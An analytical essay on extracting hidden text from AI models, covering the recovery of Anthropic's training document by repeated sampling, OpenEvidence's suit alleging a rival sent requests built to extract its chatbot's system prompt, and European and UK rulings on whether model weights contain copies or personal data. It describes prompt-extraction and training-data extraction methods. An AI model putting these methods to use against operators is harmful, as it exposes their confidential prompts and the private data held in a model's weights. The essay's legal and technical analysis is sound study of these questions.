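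Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the document was real and that the company had used it in training, and she called Weiss's version "pretty faithful" to the original. On 21 January 2026, Anthropic published a fuller version, which it calls Claude's constitution. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, gives its length as over 35,000 tokens.

Willison also writes that the recovered document was not in the system prompt, and the lengths support this. The constitution is more than ten times as long as the system prompt that Anthropic publishes for Opus 4.5, so that prompt has at most roughly 3,500 tokens, a quarter of what Weiss recovered. But an application could add other hidden text to the context, so Anthropic's confirmation that it trained the model on the document is better evidence than the lengths.

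Before Anthropic confirmed anything, the main evidence that the text was genuine was that separate runs produced the same passages. If a model were making up a passage and had two equally likely choices for each token, two independent runs would agree on 100 tokens in a row with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Long identical passages therefore show that something fixed is producing the text. This holds only if the software picks tokens at random, because a model that always picks the most likely token will also repeat a made-up passage.

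Combining runs also removes errors. If each of five runs gets 10% of the tokens wrong, independently of the others, a majority will be wrong on at most 0.9%. In a 14,000-token document, that reduces the expected number of errors from 1,400 to at most about 120. But errors that the model learned in training, such as the wrong developer names in *Just Ask*, will appear in every run, and a missing paragraph will be missing from every run.

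Agreement between runs could therefore show that the text had a stable source in the model. Only Anthropic could say whether a real document existed, whether it had trained Claude on that document, and how closely the extracted text matched it. Anthropic described the match in two words and gave no measurement. The constitution it published later is a different, longer text, so outsiders can't use it to work out how much of the original Weiss recovered.

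Anthropic could have withdrawn the model or trained it to refuse to reproduce the document, but Weiss had already posted the text. Publishing the full document was the practical remedy. Anthropic gave up little by doing so, since Askell had said when confirming the leak that the company planned to release it, and readers got an authoritative text in place of a reconstruction. A company whose pay policy leaked would gain much less from publishing the policy.

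The case most closely resembles a company deliberately fine-tuning a model on its pay policy. Anthropic wanted Claude to absorb the document and probably trained it many times on the document or on text derived from it. The recovery is therefore weak evidence about whether someone could extract a confidential file accidentally included once in a huge training set. It does show that a user can extract thousands of words of a text from a commercial model even when the text is neither famous nor public.

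### OpenEvidence's suits over its system prompt

An operator can replace a leaked system prompt the same day, but a competitor who has read it may have learned how the product works. OpenEvidence, a US company with a medical chatbot for doctors, sued its competitor Pathway Medical in February 2025. OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025) alleges that Pathway's chief medical officer registered with the identification number of a medical professional in Florida, then sent the chatbot dozens of requests designed to make it reveal its system prompt.

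Under US federal law, information is a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to protect it and it has economic value because others don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means. OpenEvidence says that only a handful of employees can see the prompt, that its terms of use forbid attempts to extract it, and that it trained the model to resist such attempts. An owner who sues must also show that the defendant improperly acquired, disclosed or used the secret.

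The complaint is weakest on whether Pathway obtained anything. It quotes the requests in detail, but alleges only "on information and belief" that Pathway obtained some or all of the prompt. Lawyers use this phrase for things their client believes but can't yet prove. Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) replies that the claim rests on a single 15-minute chat and that the complaint leaves out the chatbot's responses, which Pathway says were variations on a statement that the question was outside the service's scope.

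OpenEvidence's own log could settle what the chatbot revealed in that conversation, but not what happened in conversations that OpenEvidence hasn't linked to Pathway. According to the complaint, Pathway may have used other accounts under false names. A context log is good evidence of what a model disclosed, but it doesn't always identify the user.

Pathway also argues that the law covers acquiring a secret but not attempting to acquire one. It further argues that OpenEvidence never identified the secret, even in a confidential filing. If courts accept this second argument, the owner of a prompt will have to show it to the court and explain which parts are not common knowledge. Explaining this could be difficult if the prompt mostly tells a model to be accurate, polite and brief.

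A broader defence is that questioning a public chatbot is lawful reverse engineering. Under federal trade secret law, reverse engineering is not an improper way to learn a secret. A competitor may buy a machine and take it apart, and on this view, working out a prompt from a chatbot's answers is the same. OpenEvidence compares ordinary testing of a competitor's chatbot to tasting the competitor's soda, but prompt extraction to sneaking onto the competitor's premises for the recipe.

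The two comparisons differ in what the company has offered to the public. It offers the chatbot's answers as its product, so a competitor who infers the prompt from ordinary medical answers has a good defence. The defence is weaker if the competitor tricks the model into outputting its instructions, because the operator did not mean to supply them. The false registration weakens it further, since the same law counts misrepresentation as improper.

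Pathway responds that its officer is a Canadian physician, who would not have the US number, and that he used his own name. It also says that anyone could have typed the same requests without an account. But according to the complaint, members of the public can ask only two questions a week, so 24 requests would take 12 weeks. Pathway adds that OpenEvidence's own technical lead posed as a physician to open an account with Pathway.

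OpenEvidence also relied on a law against getting around technical locks on copyrighted works. In its answer, Pathway cites a 2024 report from the US Copyright Office. On Pathway's reading, the Office found that hostile prompts don't break a lock because they are technologically indistinguishable from ordinary ones. This is consistent with how a model receives instructions and requests, as one stream of text. An operator who keeps the secret behind a real access check would have a stronger claim and better protection.

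A future defendant could also cite how often applications leak their prompts in tests, and argue that a prompt anyone can get with a few standard requests is readily available. Courts have had little chance to consider this argument. OpenEvidence brought a similar suit against Doximity, an online network for doctors, but OpenEvidence has dropped or settled some of its cases, and a case that ends that way produces no ruling on whether a system prompt is a trade secret.

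### Two Munich rulings that weights contain copies

Copyright courts have considered more directly what a model's weights contain. In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, the German music rights society, in its case against OpenAI over song lyrics. According to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*, the court found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorized the lyrics, which were "reproducibly contained in the model".

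The evidence was the models' output. In response to simple prompts, the models repeatedly returned the same or largely similar lyrics. They did so without searching the web, which ruled out copying from the context. The court did not think it had to establish in detail how memorization works.

There are two main objections to treating weights as a copy. The first, made in Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Copyright in Formaldehyde*, is that nobody can open a file of weights and read a song in it. The second is that memorization is not reproduction because nobody can identify a particular work among the parameters. Okoń's *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law* attributes this second view to a minority of scholars and reports that most German and international scholars agree with the court.

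The first objection seems weak on its own, since nobody can read a compressed file without software either. But software recovers the same text from a compressed file every time, while a model may produce a text once in two tries or once in a million. The Munich test works well for lyrics that a model reproduces in response to simple prompts. How the test applies is unclear for an access key that an attacker could extract with probability 0.001 per try, or for a novel that a model reproduces only after thousands of altered requests.

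Munich Regional Court I's *Final Judgment of 31 July 2026* (2026) largely upheld GEMA's claims against Suno, a US company whose model generates music. The judgment concerns five musical works and the refrain of a sixth. According to JUVE Patent's *Munich Regional Court stops Suno using GEMA protected music*, nobody disputed that Suno had trained on them. This removed one uncertainty that outsiders usually face about whether the text or music was in the training data.

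Suno argued that the outputs mainly resulted from GEMA's prompts, according to the law firm CMS. Cooper made a similar objection to the summaries in the book experiments. The court rejected Suno's argument for these songs. According to Bristows' *GEMA v Suno*, short, open-ended prompts were enough to reconstruct substantial parts of the works, which is much harder to explain unless the model had memorized them.

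EU law allows copying for text and data mining, the analysis of large amounts of material by computer. Bristows reports that the court limited this exception to copies needed for the analysis and did not extend it to whole works kept in a model's parameters. A developer could therefore train on a song lawfully and still infringe copyright because the finished model retained it.

The court ordered Suno to stop storing the works as parameters or other data structures inside the model, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty*. Suno could comply by withdrawing the affected models from Germany or retraining them without the songs. It could also try unlearning, but the court's test doesn't settle whether unlearned songs are still stored in the model. If the model stopped producing the songs and a relearning attack brought them back, they would presumably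 have been in the weights all along, but GEMA would have found no evidence of them using simple prompts.

Neither Munich ruling is final. Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) noted in August that the OpenAI judgment was under appeal, and JUVE Patent reported that the Suno judgment was not yet enforceable.

### The London ruling that they do not

The High Court in London reached the opposite result on 4 November 2025, a week before the first Munich ruling. Getty Images had sued Stability AI, whose model Stable Diffusion generates pictures, over the use of its photographs. According to the law firm Shepherd and Wedderburn, Getty dropped its main copyright claim because it could not prove that the training took place in the UK. That left a claim that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country.

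According to CMS, the court accepted that a model could in principle be an "article" under the relevant law, even though it is not a physical object. But the court found that Stable Diffusion did not embody any infringing copies of Getty's works, so the claim failed.

The evidence differed from that in Munich. Getty did not try to show that the weights held particular photographs. It argued that a model could be an infringing copy because making it had involved copying, even if no copy remained in it. The judge therefore did not have to decide whether a model that reliably reproduces a particular work contains it. The two courts disagree less than their results suggest, and a London claimant with evidence like GEMA's might do better than Getty did.

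The court found a few isolated cases in which the model's pictures included Getty or iStock watermarks, and upheld a narrow part of the trade mark claim. A watermark appears on a huge number of images, far more than the few web pages that show a typical photograph. Reproducing the watermarks therefore fits the finding from language models that repetition makes memorization more likely, although the court was not testing this.

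The location of the weights also limits what a court can do. Taylor Wessing (2025) points out that a win for Getty would have covered only the versions that people in the UK download. Cloud users send requests to servers abroad and never receive the weights. Bristows reports that the model versions in the Suno case, by contrast, were stored on German servers. An owner who persuades a court that a model contains a secret may therefore still need to find a copy of the weights in that court's jurisdiction.

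The judge gave Getty permission to appeal on 16 December 2025, according to Chambers and Partners' *Copyright and AI remain in focus for 2026*. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* describes the November 2026 hearing, at which Getty was to ask the Court of Appeal to find Stability liable after all.

### Retrieval before the EU's highest court

The Court of Justice of the European Union is considering a case about both training and retrieval that involves Google's chatbot Gemini. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news sites, complained that Google had trained its models on the company's articles and that the chatbot had reproduced them in answers between June 2023 and May 2024. On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges independently, gave a non-binding opinion on how they should rule. They have not yet given judgment.

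*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) discusses training, the trained model and retrieval under separate headings. Szpunar considers the questions about training hypothetical because nothing supports the assumption that Google trained on Like Company's articles, but he presumes that the chatbot used them to answer questions. Like Company, the publisher, could therefore establish that its articles had been in the model's context well enough for the case to proceed, but could not establish that they had influenced its weights.

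On retrieval, the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) sets out two considerations. One is whether the chatbot obtained the article unlawfully, for example by getting around a paywall. The other is whether the answer only relates facts from the article or recognisably reuses its wording, to the point where the reader no longer needs the original. The provider is responsible if such use is inherent in its business model or if it has not taken credible and effective measures against it.

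Szpunar would generally let developers train on protected works under the text and data mining exception. That could be hard to reconcile with the Munich court's narrower reading, which excludes works that the finished model retains. But he calls some of his views on the hypothetical questions provisional, and he advises the judges not to answer those questions in this case.

His distinction between facts and wording also shows why copyright rulings are an imperfect guide to secrets. A chatbot that tells Bob the overseas bonus in its own words has probably not infringed copyright in the pay policy, though it has revealed what the company wanted to hide. Copyright probably does not protect a randomly generated access key. The owners of most secrets would have to rely on contracts, trade secret law or, if the secret is about a person, data protection law.

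### Whether weights hold personal data

European data protection authorities disagree about whether a language model's weights contain personal data. The Hamburg commissioner argued in 2024 that they do not, because training breaks text into tokens and leaves only statistical relations between them. On this view, people can exercise their rights to have data corrected or deleted for a system's inputs and outputs, but not for the model itself. The training must still be lawful.

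The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, said in a December 2024 opinion that authorities should judge case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. For a model to count as anonymous, the chance of extracting personal data from it must be insignificant, and so must the chance of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not. The assessment must cover all means someone is reasonably likely to use.

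The Board's approach fits the technical evidence better because it depends on what people can extract from a particular model. The result also depends on the attacker. If a prompt extracts an employee's special allowance with probability 0.001, a few thousand scripted queries will probably reveal it, so the chance of extraction is not insignificant. If the probability were one in a trillion, the chance would be insignificant for that prompt, but it may not be for someone who holds the weights.

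The difference matters most when someone asks for deletion. Under the Hamburg view, a company could filter the model's outputs and delete the source document. Under the Board's view, the request might also cover the weights, and the company could have to retrain the model or show that unlearning had worked. Supplying the policy through retrieval avoids most of this dispute, since a stored document can clearly contain personal data and an operator can delete it.

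### What a single case says about leak rates

A confirmed leak shows that leaks are possible, but not how likely they are. If 1,000 people each try once to extract a document, and each has a 0.1% chance of success, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. The chance is also 63% if a million people try and each has a one-in-a-million chance. A report of one success is therefore equally likely in both cases, although the individual success rates differ by a factor of 1,000. Nobody has published how many people tried to extract unpublished documents from commercial models before Weiss succeeded.

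Reports of leaks are also a biased sample. Someone who finds a curious document in a popular chatbot has good reason to post it, and failed attempts seldom become news, so leaks look more common than they are. But someone who finds a working access key may prefer to use it quietly, which makes leaks look rarer. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

Claimants choose their examples too. GEMA sued Suno over well-known songs, which a model is more likely to have memorized, so the result doesn't give a useful estimate of how many other songs in the training data the model memorized. If GEMA had instead drawn six songs at random from that data and found all six in the model, it could have been 95% confident that the model had memorized at least 61% of the songs. Getty's defeat is not evidence that image models rarely memorize photographs, because the court did not measure how often they do.

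OpenEvidence's complaint should count as a leak only if OpenEvidence can show that Pathway obtained the prompt. The copyright cases involve songs, photographs and news articles that anyone could already find. Of these cases, only Anthropic's is a confirmed extraction of an unpublished company document from a model's weights. It involved one document, which Anthropic had deliberately trained the model on.
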